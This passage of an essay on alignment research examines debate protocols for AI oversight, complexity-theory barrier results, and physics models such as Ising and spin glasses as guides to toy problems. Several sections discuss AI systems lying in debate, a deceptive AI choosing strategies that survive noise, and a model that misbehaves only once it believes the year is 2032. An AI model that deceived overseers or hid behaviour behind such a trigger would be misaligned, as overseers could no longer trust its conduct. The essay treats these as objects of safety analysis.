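*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) tries to recover this advantage by giving the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim for which she thinks his estimate is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. She scores when she correctly predicts how his estimates will shift from one round to the next or, in the last round, how they differ from a person's judgement.

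Suppose Alice splits the flawed argument into ten groups of 100 steps, then one group into ten groups of ten, and finally one of these into single steps. Bob is sure that there is one flaw but has no idea where it is. He gives each group in the first round a 10% chance of containing it, each group in the second round 1%, and each step in the last round 0.1%. These estimates are consistent, and Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so on average she gains nothing by challenging them. Bob has also given her overall claim a probability of zero, so he wins without finding the flaw.

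To win, an honest Alice has to be able to answer every subclaim that comes up, and her argument has to be *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. For example, suppose eight of twelve studies find that a drug works. The majority disappears if two of the eight are wrong, so if the doubt is spread evenly across the eight, each must have a 25% chance of being wrong before the conclusion can be certain to fail. The doubt grows by a factor of four at most. In a chain of 1,000 steps that all have to hold, a 0.1% doubt about each step can be enough to make the conclusion certain to fail, so the doubt can grow by a factor of 1,000.

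If either condition fails, Alice can lose even when she is right, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can still beat a dishonest Alice on average. Developers could also notice the problem, because Alice's average score would stay below a known threshold. The protocol therefore passes the test much better than the 2018 game, since false assumptions make it less useful but don't make it accept lies.

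It is an open question how much less useful debate would be. Barnes and Christiano point out that an expert is often justified in being 90% sure of something without being able to give a layperson an argument for it, because the expert relies on concepts and instincts built up over many cases. If debate rejects most answers of this kind, developers will be tempted to supervise them some other way, which would bring back the original danger.

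The 2025 theorem was also wrong at first, because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities. Three researchers who are now co-authors found and fixed the error, and a version dated July 2026 uses the overall probability of each subclaim instead. The main theorem of the 2023 paper has a proof in Lean, a program that checks every step. Such a check might have caught the mistake in the 2025 theorem, but it couldn't have shown whether the arguments people care about are stable.

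### Two results from 2026

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) is about the judge's time. Suppose Alice writes out a computation with about a million elementary steps, and Bob points to one. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob means and three more to check it. For every problem that debate can settle efficiently, the amount the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. But this result again assumes all-powerful debaters, and reading those 23 bits doesn't help the judge if Bob can't find the flaw.

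In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object to two other assumptions: that the debaters are equally able and that one of them is truthful. They remove Bob, leaving a single prover. Other researchers had proved that a single prover can't convince an efficient checker of every computation that depends on human judgement, so Chen and colleagues restrict the computations. In one of their two settings, the computation must be robust, meaning that its result stays the same if a small share of the human judgements are wrong. If that share is 1%, one version of the method needs on the order of 100 human judgements, however long the computation is. This version assumes that the AI has only polynomial computing power.

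Robustness is similar to stability, but a failure of robustness is more dangerous. In prover-estimator debate, an unstable argument makes an honest prover lose. In the single-prover method, robustness keeps a dishonest prover from winning, so a false answer can get through if people wrongly believe a task is robust. The argument with 1,000 steps and one fatal flaw is an example. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer, but they haven't yet run experiments to find out which real tasks qualify.

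### Does training reach the equilibrium?

These debate theorems assume debaters who play well enough, usually at an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy. Training may not produce such debaters. Irving and colleagues described in 2018 one way it could fail. Both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to refute lies because they no longer meet any, and then one starts lying and wins for a while. Self-play had worked very well in Go, but Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that explained why it should settle on optimal play.

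The experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" did not test whether training produces debaters that play well. A judge program tried to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them. The debaters were untrained and chose each pixel by searching 10,000 simulated continuations, with full access to the judge. The result is evidence that honesty has an advantage when both sides play a small game well.

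The 2025 paper proves a theorem about equilibria in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds his best response. If her arguments are almost always stable and she can almost always answer the subclaims, she answers nearly every question correctly. The proof has to show that there is a good enough Bob who doesn't need vastly more computation than Alice. It constructs him by repeatedly correcting his estimates until she can't distinguish them from the truth. Each correction uses the true answers, which nobody has, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the procedure "cannot be run". Training would have to find Bob some other way. The guaranteed limit on his size also grows quickly with the number of subclaims per round, by a factor of 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

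Language models provide some encouraging evidence. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports this improvement on questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. The debaters know more than the judge, but they don't have to reason better. They can presumably refute most lies by finding the right passage, so the study doesn't test whether training copes with obfuscated arguments.

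*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, treats training as a separate requirement. Besides debate, its argument requires guarantees that the models explore enough during training, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input. Training also has to continue while the system is in use, and even then the argument covers only settings where individual mistakes aren't very harmful.

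### Who defines the question?

Another assumption is that the claim to be checked can be stated, and Aaronson objects that stating it may be most of the problem. Debate theorists try to get round this by treating human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions without anyone knowing how it works. The 2023 paper notes that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that can consult such a box, whereas the corresponding theorem for debate still holds. This is the main reason for having two debaters. Debate therefore doesn't require anyone to define "nice" mathematically, as long as people can recognise it in one small step at a time.

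This answers part of the objection, but someone still has to explain how the small steps combine to answer the large question. In Chen and colleagues' model, the checker has a full description of the computation and lacks only the power to run it. They leave open the case where people don't know how to do the task at all, which matters most for superhuman AI.

The oracle also has to be right. Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that judges would favour whatever they already believed, and the 2025 paper lists systematic human errors among the problems still to solve. If people consistently misjudge what a nice AI would do, perfect debaters will give them an answer that fits the misjudgement. Assuming a correct oracle therefore leaves much of Aaronson's 90% unsolved.

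### Irving's case for theory

Irving has since co-founded Resolution, an alignment research organisation. In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he argued that experiments on current models can't replace theory, because AI companies have no data from superintelligent systems. Today's models can argue back and forth for only a couple of turns before their accuracy falls, while people can debate for hours and make dozens or hundreds of points. He says some known obstacles to oversight don't show up at the current scale. But a theorist can model a system with superhuman instincts and limited computing power, and ask which methods of oversight would still work on it.

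The history of debate only partly supports him. The 2018 theorem modeled future AI but left out the limit on computing power that makes obfuscated arguments possible. An experiment made the problem hard to ignore, although it used people as stand-ins for future AI. Once the experiment had shown what was missing, theorists could add it to the model, which led to the protocols in the 2023 and 2025 papers. Irving, who co-wrote both papers, still says that nobody has a good solution to obfuscated arguments. He also says that nobody can currently prove, even in a toy setting, that current oversight methods would keep working for superintelligent AI.

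## Testing whether a method can reach the full problem

The weak judge in the debate theorems comes from computational complexity, the study of how much computing a problem requires. Researchers in that field have often found methods that solve a simplified problem but don't extend to the full one. In the 1980s they proved a series of striking results about restricted kinds of computation, and some hoped the same methods would settle the field's main question. Within about ten years they had proved that most of these methods could not settle it.

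The main question is whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), illustrates the question with a *clique*, a group of 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group is easy, since it means looking up 44,850 friendships. But there are far too many possible groups to try them all, and nobody knows a significantly faster way to find a clique. Finding cliques is one of tens of thousands of equivalent NP problems, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. Basu and Sabin report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026) that most computer scientists believe no such method exists.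 The question was still open in early December 2026.

### Weaker circuits

A proof that P and NP differ has to rule out every fast algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. Researchers tried to do this with circuits, which are fixed networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. Every polynomial-time algorithm has an equivalent family of circuits whose size grows polynomially, so it would be enough to show that circuits for finding cliques must grow faster. But in 1984, the best proven lower bound for a specific NP problem with *n* inputs was about 3*n* gates. Researchers therefore studied circuits too weak to do everything an algorithm can.

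One restriction is on depth, the number of gates a signal passes through. For example, a circuit with two layers, in which many AND gates feed one OR gate, can compute *parity*, which is whether an odd number of the inputs are 1. Each AND gate has to depend on every input, because flipping an input that it ignores would change the parity but not the gate's output. So each AND gate outputs 1 for only one pattern of inputs, and the circuit needs one AND gate for each of the 2^(*n*−1) odd patterns. With 100 inputs, that is about 6 × 10^29 gates. With a third layer, the designer can split the inputs into ten blocks of ten, and 10,753 gates are enough.

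Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved in 1981 that no fixed number of layers is enough to keep the circuits at polynomial size as the inputs grow. Miklós Ajtai proved this independently. Furst and colleagues' method is to set most of the inputs at random:

1. A gate with many inputs almost certainly becomes constant. If 90% of the inputs are set by coin flips, the chance that an AND gate with 50 inputs receives no 0 is about 1 in 10 trillion.
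2. The gates that survive depend on few inputs, so they can be rearranged and merged with the next layer.
3. After a few repetitions, a small circuit has collapsed into something trivial.
4. Parity never collapses, because flipping any input that is still free changes the answer.

In 1986 Johan Håstad improved the bound to nearly match the size of the best known circuits. For depth *d*, the number of gates must grow exponentially in the (*d* − 1)th root of *n*.

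Another restriction bans NOT gates. Circuits without them, called monotone circuits, can still find cliques, because adding a friendship never destroys a clique. In 1985 Alexander Razborov proved that monotone circuits for cliques must grow faster than any polynomial, and others soon made the bound exponential. Razborov's proof replaces each gate with a simpler approximation. Each replacement introduces few errors, but the final circuit makes many errors about cliques, so the original must have had many gates. Finding cliques is as hard as any problem in NP, so the only remaining step seemed to be showing that NOT gates don't help much.

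### The same proof for an easy problem

NOT gates do help, as Razborov found in the same year. The *perfect matching* problem is to divide a group into pairs of friends with nobody left over. Adding friendships never makes this harder, so monotone circuits can solve it too. Razborov's method shows that these circuits must also grow faster than any polynomial. But Jack Edmonds had published a fast algorithm for matching in 1965, so ordinary circuits for it are small.

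In 1988, Éva Tardos showed that another problem with a fast algorithm needs exponentially large monotone circuits, so the exponential monotone bound for cliques did not set them apart from problems with fast algorithms. A year later, Razborov proved that his method, in its original form, gives only weak bounds for circuits with NOT gates.

Parity is also easy without the restriction. A circuit whose depth can grow with the input computes the parity of 100 inputs with fewer than 400 gates. This doesn't yet show that the method of random settings is useless for general circuits, since someone might apply it, or a similar method, to a problem that is hard for them.

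Razborov and Steven Rudich addressed that possibility in 1994. They noticed that the known bounds for circuits with NOT gates all relied on a certain kind of property. No function with small circuits of the relevant kind has the property, a random function often has it, and a computer can test for it fairly quickly from the function's full table of values. For parity, the property is roughly that the function doesn't become constant when most of its inputs are fixed. They called such arguments *natural proofs*.

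Suppose someone finds such a property for general circuits. Cryptographers use pseudorandom functions, which have small circuits but which no efficient test can distinguish from random functions. The property would distinguish them efficiently, because random functions often have it and pseudorandom ones never do. It would therefore give a fast way to break ciphers that most cryptographers think are hard to break. So if strong enough pseudorandom functions exist, no natural proof can show that P and NP differ.

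Nobody has proved that pseudorandom functions exist. That would itself imply that P and NP differ.

### Two worlds with opposite answers

An older result gave reason to doubt a different set of methods. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay imagined giving every program an oracle, a black box that answers certain questions in one step. They found one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different.

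The first box answers any question in PSPACE, which makes finding a solution as easy as checking one. The second can hide a single string of *n* bits. A program can check a guess at the string with one question but may need 2^*n* questions to find it, which is about 10^15 when *n* is 50.

Many arguments about programs rely only on running them and looking at their output. Such an argument works equally well if the programs have a box. It therefore can't prove that P and NP differ, because the same proof would apply with the first box, where they are equal. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, uses this as his example of a formal *barrier result*, a proof that no version of a method will work. He contrasts it with informal remarks in papers that their methods won't extend, which may only mean that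 the researchers ran out of ideas.

A barrier covers only the methods it defines, though. The proof that IP = PSPACE, the theorem about questioning an all-powerful prover, escapes the 1975 barrier because it turns logical formulas into polynomials and so depends on more than programs' outputs. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) describes a recent paper that constructs a box with which interactive proofs can't verify everything a quantum computer can solve quickly, although they can without it. In 2008 Aaronson and Avi Wigderson extended the barrier to cover the use of polynomials.

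### The nearby-setting test

In each of these cases, researchers found that a method was inadequate by asking whether the same argument would prove something false in a similar setting. A researcher lists the properties of the problem that the argument uses, then looks for another case that has all of them but where the conclusion is known to be false. If there is one, the argument can't be right as it stands, and the difference between the two cases is a clue to what the argument is missing.

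Terence Tao applied the test to fluids. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, where some quantity such as speed becomes infinite. To prove that it stays smooth, they had little besides general upper bounds on the equations' nonlinear part and the energy identity, which implies that a flow never has more energy than it started with.

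Energy is a weak constraint at small scales. Suppose a flow shrinks to half its width and doubles its speed. Its volume falls to an eighth and the square of its speed rises fourfold, so it needs only half the energy. After ten such steps, the flow is 1,024 times faster and needs only 1/1,024 of the original energy. Under the equations' natural scaling, each step takes a quarter as long as the last, so infinitely many steps fit into a finite time.

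In *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation*, Tao (2014) replaced the nonlinear part of the Navier-Stokes equations with an averaged version that obeys the same energy identity and essentially all the same upper bounds. He then constructed solutions of the averaged equation that develop a singularity. Any proof of smoothness that used only the energy identity and those bounds would also apply to the averaged equation, where its conclusion is false.

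Tao also thought his construction hinted at how the real equations might break down, and he was increasingly inclined to believe that they could. In September 2026, 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model confirmed that they can by finding a singularity in the real equations, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes. So no method could have proved smoothness. A barrier result alone can't show that a conclusion is false, since an argument can fail even when its conclusion is true. But when every known route to a conclusion fails for the same reason, that is a reason to ask whether the conclusion is false.

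Simplified problems have also been a good guide to the Navier–Stokes problem. Shortly before OpenAI's announcement, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster found singularities in three simpler equations for fluids. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains their strategy, which builds on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They start with a smooth flow under an external force and repeatedly add ripples of higher and higher frequency. Each ripple makes the flow more extreme but requires only a very small change to the force. Tao could describe the strategy for a completely abstract equation, and he judged it very likely to extend to Navier–Stokes.

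The difference may come partly from what people were trying to prove. Showing that a singularity can form takes only one example, so a mathematician extending the result to the full problem only has to repair one construction. A lower bound on circuits has to rule out every small circuit, and lifting a restriction adds a vast number of new circuits to rule out.

### The algebraic version of P versus NP

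In November 2026, AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a result about algebraic circuits, which add and multiply numbers where ordinary circuits combine true and false values. Complexity theorists had treated the result as a "warmup" for P versus NP since the late 1970s, as Aaronson (2026) puts it in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

The *determinant* of a table of numbers with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d* is *ad* − *bc*. The *permanent* is the same without the minus signs, so here it is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, small algebraic circuits can compute the determinant, but Leslie Valiant conjectured that they can't compute the permanent. This conjecture is called VP ≠ VNP. Anthropic's proof shows that circuits computing the permanent of an *n* × *n* table must have size at least 2^(*k*(log *n*)^(4/3)) for some positive constant *k*, which grows faster than any polynomial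 but much more slowly than an exponential.

Arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0 is an obvious nearby setting in which to test this proof. Plus and minus are the same there, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. A correct proof therefore has to fail in that setting, and both proofs exclude exactly that kind of arithmetic. They also end with a diagonalization, an old technique for constructing something different from every item on a list. Aaronson expects the diagonalization to get them past the natural proofs barrier.

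It is much less clear that the result brings anyone closer to P versus NP. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow points out that algebraic circuits could be far weaker than ordinary ones. For example, trying random numbers is an easy way to test whether an algebraic circuit always outputs zero, but the corresponding test for even a two-layer circuit of ANDs and ORs is as hard as finding cliques. He concludes that the proof gives no technique for handling the full power of computation.

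A result on matrix multiplication from the same week has the same limitation. OpenAI proved that circuits using the four operations of arithmetic need at least *n*^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) notes that nobody has proved this for circuits that work on individual bits. Gasarch reports that informed observers expect such a proof to take a long time, though he suggests it might take only 35 days.

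His joke has some truth to it. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, says he had never expected a matrix multiplication bound of this kind to be much easier than P versus NP itself, and that he now feels a proof that P and NP differ is "not far". Fortnow doesn't expect one in his lifetime. They agree on what has been proved and which barriers remain, but disagree about how soon new methods will arrive. The nearby-setting test can rule out a method, but it can't help predict when someone will find a better one.

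### Random oracles and the simplex method

The circuit results were at least about weaker versions of the full problem, but researchers sometimes replace part of a problem with a stand-in that differs from it in exactly the way that matters.

Cryptographers often do this with hash functions, which are public programs that turn a message into a short, scrambled string. Real hash functions are hard to prove anything about, so cryptographers assume the function is a *random oracle*, a box that gives every new message a random output. They prove that a scheme is secure with the box, then use a real hash function in its place.

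In 1998 Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi constructed schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. Roughly, they took a secure signature scheme and added a trapdoor. Before signing, the signer runs the message as a program, with the message itself as input, and reveals the secret key if the output matches the message's hash. With a random oracle the two almost never match, because no short program can predict the oracle's outputs. But a real hash function is a short program, so an attacker can submit its code as the message and get the key.

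Nobody would build this scheme, and many cryptographers kept using random oracles because schemes designed for ordinary purposes seemed to hold up. That defence weakened in 2025, when Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov used a related trick to make a standard type of proof system accept false statements whatever hash function it used. They did have to specially design the computation being verified.

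A random oracle is a stand-in that makes schemes look safer than they are. The stand-in used to judge the simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, was too pessimistic. The method solves problems such as finding the most profitable production plan within limits on labour and materials. The possible plans form a many-sided solid, and the method moves from corner to corner, improving the profit at each step. In practice, the number of steps is usually a small multiple of the number of limits.

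Victor Klee and George Minty showed in 1972 that the simplex method can be extremely slow. They squashed a cube slightly so that Dantzig's rule for choosing the next corner makes the method visit every corner before reaching the best one. In 50 dimensions that takes about 10^15 steps, or 36 years at a million steps a second. Anyone who judged the method by its worst case would have rejected a very useful algorithm.

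Averaging over random problems didn't fully explain the simplex method's success, because real problems don't look random. In 2001 Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proposed *smoothed analysis*, in which an adversary picks the worst problem they can and then small random errors are added to every number. They proved that for one version of the simplex method, the expected number of steps is then polynomial in the size of the problem and in one over the size of the errors. Bad cases such as Klee and Minty's need very precise numbers, but the figures for a factory's costs always contain some error.

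Smoothed analysis can be an argument against ARC's worst-case method, which rejects a training method because of one consistent story of failure, when that failure depends on a coincidence that small disturbances would destroy. But random errors protect the simplex method because nobody gets to respond to them. A deceptive AI could choose a strategy that works despite the noise, so smoothed analysis gives no reason to dismiss stories about deception. To set aside a worst case, a researcher has to explain what would stop it from arising in the real system.

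### What the restricted problems were good for

The results on restricted circuits never settled P versus NP, but they had other uses. Nathan Linial, Yishay Mansour and Noam Nisan used Håstad's method to show that a program can learn from random examples what a constant-depth circuit computes, much faster than by brute force. Pavel Pudlák used monotone bounds to show that some true statements require exponentially long proofs in one well-known proof system.

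The parity bound also applies to an idealised kind of language model. In 2022 Yiding Hao, Dana Angluin and Robert Frank showed that transformers in which each attention head attends to only one position can compute only what constant-depth circuits of polynomial size can. Such a model therefore can't compute the parity of long inputs in a single pass. Furst and colleagues could hardly have had this application in mind in 1981, and it would not have been a good reason to fund their work.

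### How much of this carries over to alignment

P versus NP has an exact statement, so complexity theorists knew what their simplified versions left out. They could put the missing NOT gates back and check whether the bound still held. They could also define a class of methods and prove that none of them would work. Nobody can yet do this for alignment, because the full problem has no exact statement.

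Even an exactly stated problem can fail to capture what people care about. Fortnow notes that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or differ from NP while existing software handles the cases that matter. A milder case occurred in October 2026, when OpenAI refuted the *exponential-time hypothesis*, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, by giving a faster algorithm for deciding whether certain logical formulas can be true. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the algorithm gives nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into formulas adds too many variables. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm does nothing cleverer than trying every possibility on inputs with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input.

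The nearby-setting test requires only a case where everyone agrees that the conclusion is false, not a full definition of the problem. Suppose someone argues that an AI is safe because it behaved well in every test. Hilton's imagined model, which misbehaves only once it is sure that the year is 2032, would pass the same tests, so passing them is not enough to show that an AI is safe. Matolcsi's objection to taking a model's good behaviour as given has the same form.

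ARC's reason for watching training is that a finished network's weights might be too scrambled to read. This is probably the closest thing alignment has to the natural proofs barrier, and it also depends on an unproved assumption from cryptography. But Razborov and Rudich showed that the existing proofs fell within their barrier, while nobody has shown that training ever produces a network scrambled in this way.

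## Finding a reason why the omitted details do not matter

Barrier results and nearby cases can show that an omission matters. When nobody finds such an omission, the missing details may be harmless, or people may not have looked hard enough. To rely on a toy problem, a researcher needs a positive reason why the missing details make no difference. Physicists have such a reason for a very simple model of a magnet, but they found it decades after the first person to study the model drew a false conclusion from it.

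### Ising's chain

In 1920 the physicist Wilhelm Lenz proposed the model and gave it to his student Ernst Ising. Each atom has a spin that points up or down. Two neighbours have energy −*J* if their spins point the same way and +*J* if they point opposite ways, and atoms further apart don't affect each other directly. Heat flips spins at random. The question is whether most spins across the whole magnet can point the same way at some temperature above absolute zero, with no outside field to line them up.

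Ising solved the model for a single line of atoms in 1925 and found that interactions between neighboring atoms can't keep the line magnetized at any temperature above absolute zero. As de Oliveira (2025) recounts in *Origins of the Ising model*, he also argued, wrongly, that a three-dimensional magnet would behave the same way. But *The Fate of Ernst Ising and the Fate of his Model* (2017) quotes him as finding it "imaginable" that a spatial model would have the stability that the chain lacked.

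Other physicists knew that something was wrong, since iron is magnetic, but they blamed different omissions. Werner Heisenberg suggested in a 1928 letter that Ising had given each atom too few neighbours. John van Vleck thought in 1932 that the spins should have been free to point in any direction, not just up or down. Wolfgang Pauli thought that the three dimensions of a crystal were essential. He came closest, because the model failed for having only one dimension, although two are enough. A chain still isn't a magnet if each atom has a few more neighbours or if the spins can point in any direction. Even a complete list of what Ising had left out would not have shown the three physicists which omission mattered.

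### Counting boundaries

Start with a chain whose spins all point up, and flip every spin to the right of some atom. Only one pair of neighbours now disagrees, so the energy rises by 2*J*, however long the chain is. But in a chain of *N* atoms the boundary can sit in about *N* places, which gives it an entropy of *k* ln *N*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At temperature *T*, a boundary is likely to appear if it lowers the free energy, which is the energy minus *T* times the entropy. The change is

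2*J* − *kT* ln *N*.

At any temperature above zero, this is negative once *N* exceeds e^(2*J*/*kT*). If *kT* is a tenth of *J*, the threshold is about 485 million atoms, or 12 centimetres of chain at a typical atomic spacing. Longer chains break up into stretches of up and down.

On a square grid, the boundary is a line around an island of flipped spins. A line of length *L* separates *L* pairs of neighbours, so it costs 2*JL*. At each step the line can go straight on, left or right, which allows roughly 3^*L* shapes and an entropy of *kL* ln 3. The change in free energy is now

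*L*(2*J* − *kT* ln 3).

Energy and entropy both grow with *L*, so the temperature determines which has the larger effect. Below 2*J*/(*k* ln 3), or about 1.82 *J*/*k*, long boundaries require too much energy and the magnet stays ordered. Lars Onsager's exact solution of 1944 puts the transition at 2.27 *J*/*k*. The rough estimate is lower because it counts all 3^*L* paths as boundaries, though many cross themselves or never close. In three dimensions the boundary is a surface whose energy grows with its area, and the magnet also stays ordered at low temperatures.

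Rudolf Peierls used an argument of this kind in 1936, eight years before anyone solved the two-dimensional model. *The Survival of Ernst Ising and the Struggle to Solve His Model* (2022) defends Ising by saying that solving the model in higher dimensions was a "mission impossible" in his day. But Peierls only needed to see why the chain fails to be a magnet, and that the reason, a boundary with a fixed energy, no longer applies when the atoms form a grid. In alignment, people can often ask whether the reason a theorem holds carries over to the target problem long before they can solve that problem.

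### Why xenon behaves like a grid of spins

Even in three dimensions, the Ising model leaves out almost everything about a real magnet. But it gives the right value of the exponent β for some magnets, whose magnetisation shrinks to zero in proportion to (*T*c − *T*)^β as they warm towards their transition temperature *T*c. It also gives the right value for fluids. In a closed vessel, the difference in density between a liquid and its vapour shrinks to zero in the same way as they warm towards a critical temperature.

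*Universality and RG Explanations* (Batterman, 2017) reprints exponents that the physicist Leo Kadanoff collected in 1971. The last column below gives the factor by which the magnetisation, or the difference in density, falls when the temperature gets ten times closer to the transition.

| System | Exponent β | Falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field theory | 1/2 | 3.2 |
| Ising model, two dimensions | 1/8 | 1.3 |
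| Ising model, three dimensions | 0.315 | 2.1 |
| Carbon dioxide and xenon | 0.35 | 2.2 |

More precise work since then has found a value of about 0.33 for both the three-dimensional model and the fluids. Mean-field theory, in which each spin responds to the average of the whole magnet instead of to its neighbours, gives a very inaccurate value.

Physicists call this agreement *universality*. Kadanoff hypothesized that the exponents depend only on the number of dimensions and the symmetry of whatever becomes ordered, for example whether it has two opposite states or can point in any direction. By this rule, superfluid helium and xenon belong in different classes, because the order in helium has a direction in a plane and not just a sign. Batterman puts them in the same class because their measured exponents were so close, but later measurements separate them, at about 0.35 for helium and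 0.33 for xenon.

The explanation comes from the *renormalization group*, a way of describing the same system at larger and larger scales:

1. Divide the grid into small blocks and replace each block with a single spin, for instance by majority vote.
2. Shrink the picture until the blocks are as close together as the atoms were.
3. Work out how strongly the new spins affect each other, and start again.

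An exact version for Ising's chain removes every second atom. Let *K* = *J*/*kT* be the strength of the coupling relative to the heat. The strength *K*′ between the remaining atoms satisfies tanh *K*′ = (tanh *K*)². If *K* starts at 2, it falls to 1.65 after one round and to less than 0.01 after seven, so atoms 128 places apart hardly affect each other. The coupling fades like this from any starting temperature above zero, which is Ising's result again. On a square grid, the coupling neither fades nor grows at one temperature, the transition temperature.

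At the transition, the magnet contains patches of aligned spins of every size, so it looks much the same after each round. A detail that the model left out, such as a weak pull between second neighbours, shifts the transition temperature, but its other effects shrink with each round. If they halve each round, about a thousandth of them remains after ten. Physicists call such details *irrelevant*. Systems that differ only in irrelevant details approach the same large-scale description, called a fixed point, so they have the same exponents.

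Universality is a far better reason than a resemblance, but it covers very little. It explains why water and carbon dioxide share a critical exponent, but not why water reaches its critical point at 647 kelvin and carbon dioxide at 304, because those temperatures depend on the molecules. Anyone who says that a toy problem's omissions are harmless therefore has to say which quantity they don't affect. A model might correctly describe how a failure develops and still be useless for predicting when it starts.

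### Spin glasses

In some magnetic alloys, such as copper with a little manganese, some pairs of atoms have lower energy when their spins point the same way and others when their spins point opposite ways, more or less at random. Each spin can point in only two directions, so if every pair among three atoms has lower energy with opposite spins, at least one pair must still point the same way. Such a material is called a *spin glass*, and it has no obvious lowest-energy arrangement.

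In 1975 David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick simplified the problem by letting every spin interact with every other. Giorgio Parisi worked out the solution a few years later. At low temperature the model has a great many stable states, related like the branches of a family tree. Mathematicians eventually proved Parisi right about the model, and Michel Talagrand's proof appeared in 2006.

Like mean-field theory, the model has no distances in it, so people still argue about whether it describes a three-dimensional material. Chilin, Marinari and colleagues (2026), in *On the true low-energy excitations of the three-dimensional spin glass*, set out four positions. These differ over what happens when about half the spins in a large sample flip:

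| Picture | Cost of the flip | Boundary of the flipped region |
|---|---|---|
| Replica symmetry breaking (Parisi) | Stays small in larger samples | Fills the whole volume |
| Droplet | Grows with the sample | Doesn't fill it |
| Chaotic pairs | Grows with the sample | Fills the whole volume |
| Trivial–non-trivial | Stays small in larger samples | Doesn't fill it |

In the droplet picture, the material has only one pair of opposite states, like an ordinary magnet.

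Experiments can't settle the matter, because a real spin glass below its transition temperature never reaches equilibrium. Chilin and colleagues, who include Parisi, simulated cubes of up to 18 spins a side at about a fifth of the transition temperature. They compared states that differed in half their spins and measured the share of neighbouring spin pairs cut by the boundary between the spins that differed and those that matched. The share was 34% in cubes with 4 spins a side and 20% in the largest. If it levels off above zero as the cubes grow, the boundary fills the volume.

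The best fit found by Chilin and colleagues levels off at about 10%, as Parisi's picture requires. On that fit, however, half of what they measured in the largest cubes is due to the cubes being small. A simple decline to zero fits the data badly, but a decline to zero with a correction term remains possible. They say that a boundary that fills the volume is the most economical description of their results, but that no simulation could prove it.

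Two later papers differ in how far they support the existence of many states. In *Chaos picture of spin glasses*, Wang (2026) thinks the simulations are compelling evidence for many states, but doesn't think that large flips usually take little energy. He argues that a small change of temperature can alter which state dominates, and that more than one state has substantial weight during the changeover. He acknowledges that part of the argument is heuristic. In *Absence of σ-criticality in Short-Range Spin Glasses*, Newman and Stein (2026) prove that changing a single coupling can't make an infinite sample's lowest-energy state less stable overall. If it could, the material would have to have many such states, so their proof rules out one way of showing that there are many but leaves open whether there are.

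Half a century after Sherrington and Kirkpatrick published their model, physicists have a proven, exact solution to it but still can't say whether it describes the material correctly, because they lack an argument that distance doesn't matter. Most expect that it doesn't in more than six dimensions, but Chilin and colleagues say that physicists can't yet determine analytically what changes below six. There is some reason to worry that distance does matter, since mean-field theory also ignores it and wrongly predicts that Ising's chain is a magnet.

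The solution has been useful in other fields, including computer science. In many scheduling problems, for instance, any task can conflict with any other, so there are no distances for a model to leave out.

### Batterman and Rice against Lange

In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) turned the reasoning behind universality into a general account of how very unrealistic models can explain anything. They think the explanation lies in showing why the differences between a model and a real system are irrelevant, whereas the usual view is that the model explains the system because the two have certain features in common.

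Their main example is a model of a fluid in which particles hop around a hexagonal grid and collide by simple rules. No real fluid works like this, but averages over many grid points reproduce how water moves through a pipe, with its speed following a parabola from fastest in the middle to slowest at the walls. A renormalization argument removes the details on which the model and real fluids differ. It leaves three features: particles only affect others nearby, collisions conserve quantities such as momentum, and the grid is symmetrical enough.

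Marc Lange replied in *On “Minimal Model Explanations”* (2015) with three objections:

- If belonging to the same class as water lets the grid explain the water, then the water should equally explain the grid, and no scientist would say that.
- Belonging to the same class is itself a feature that the two have in common, so the new account collapses into the old one.
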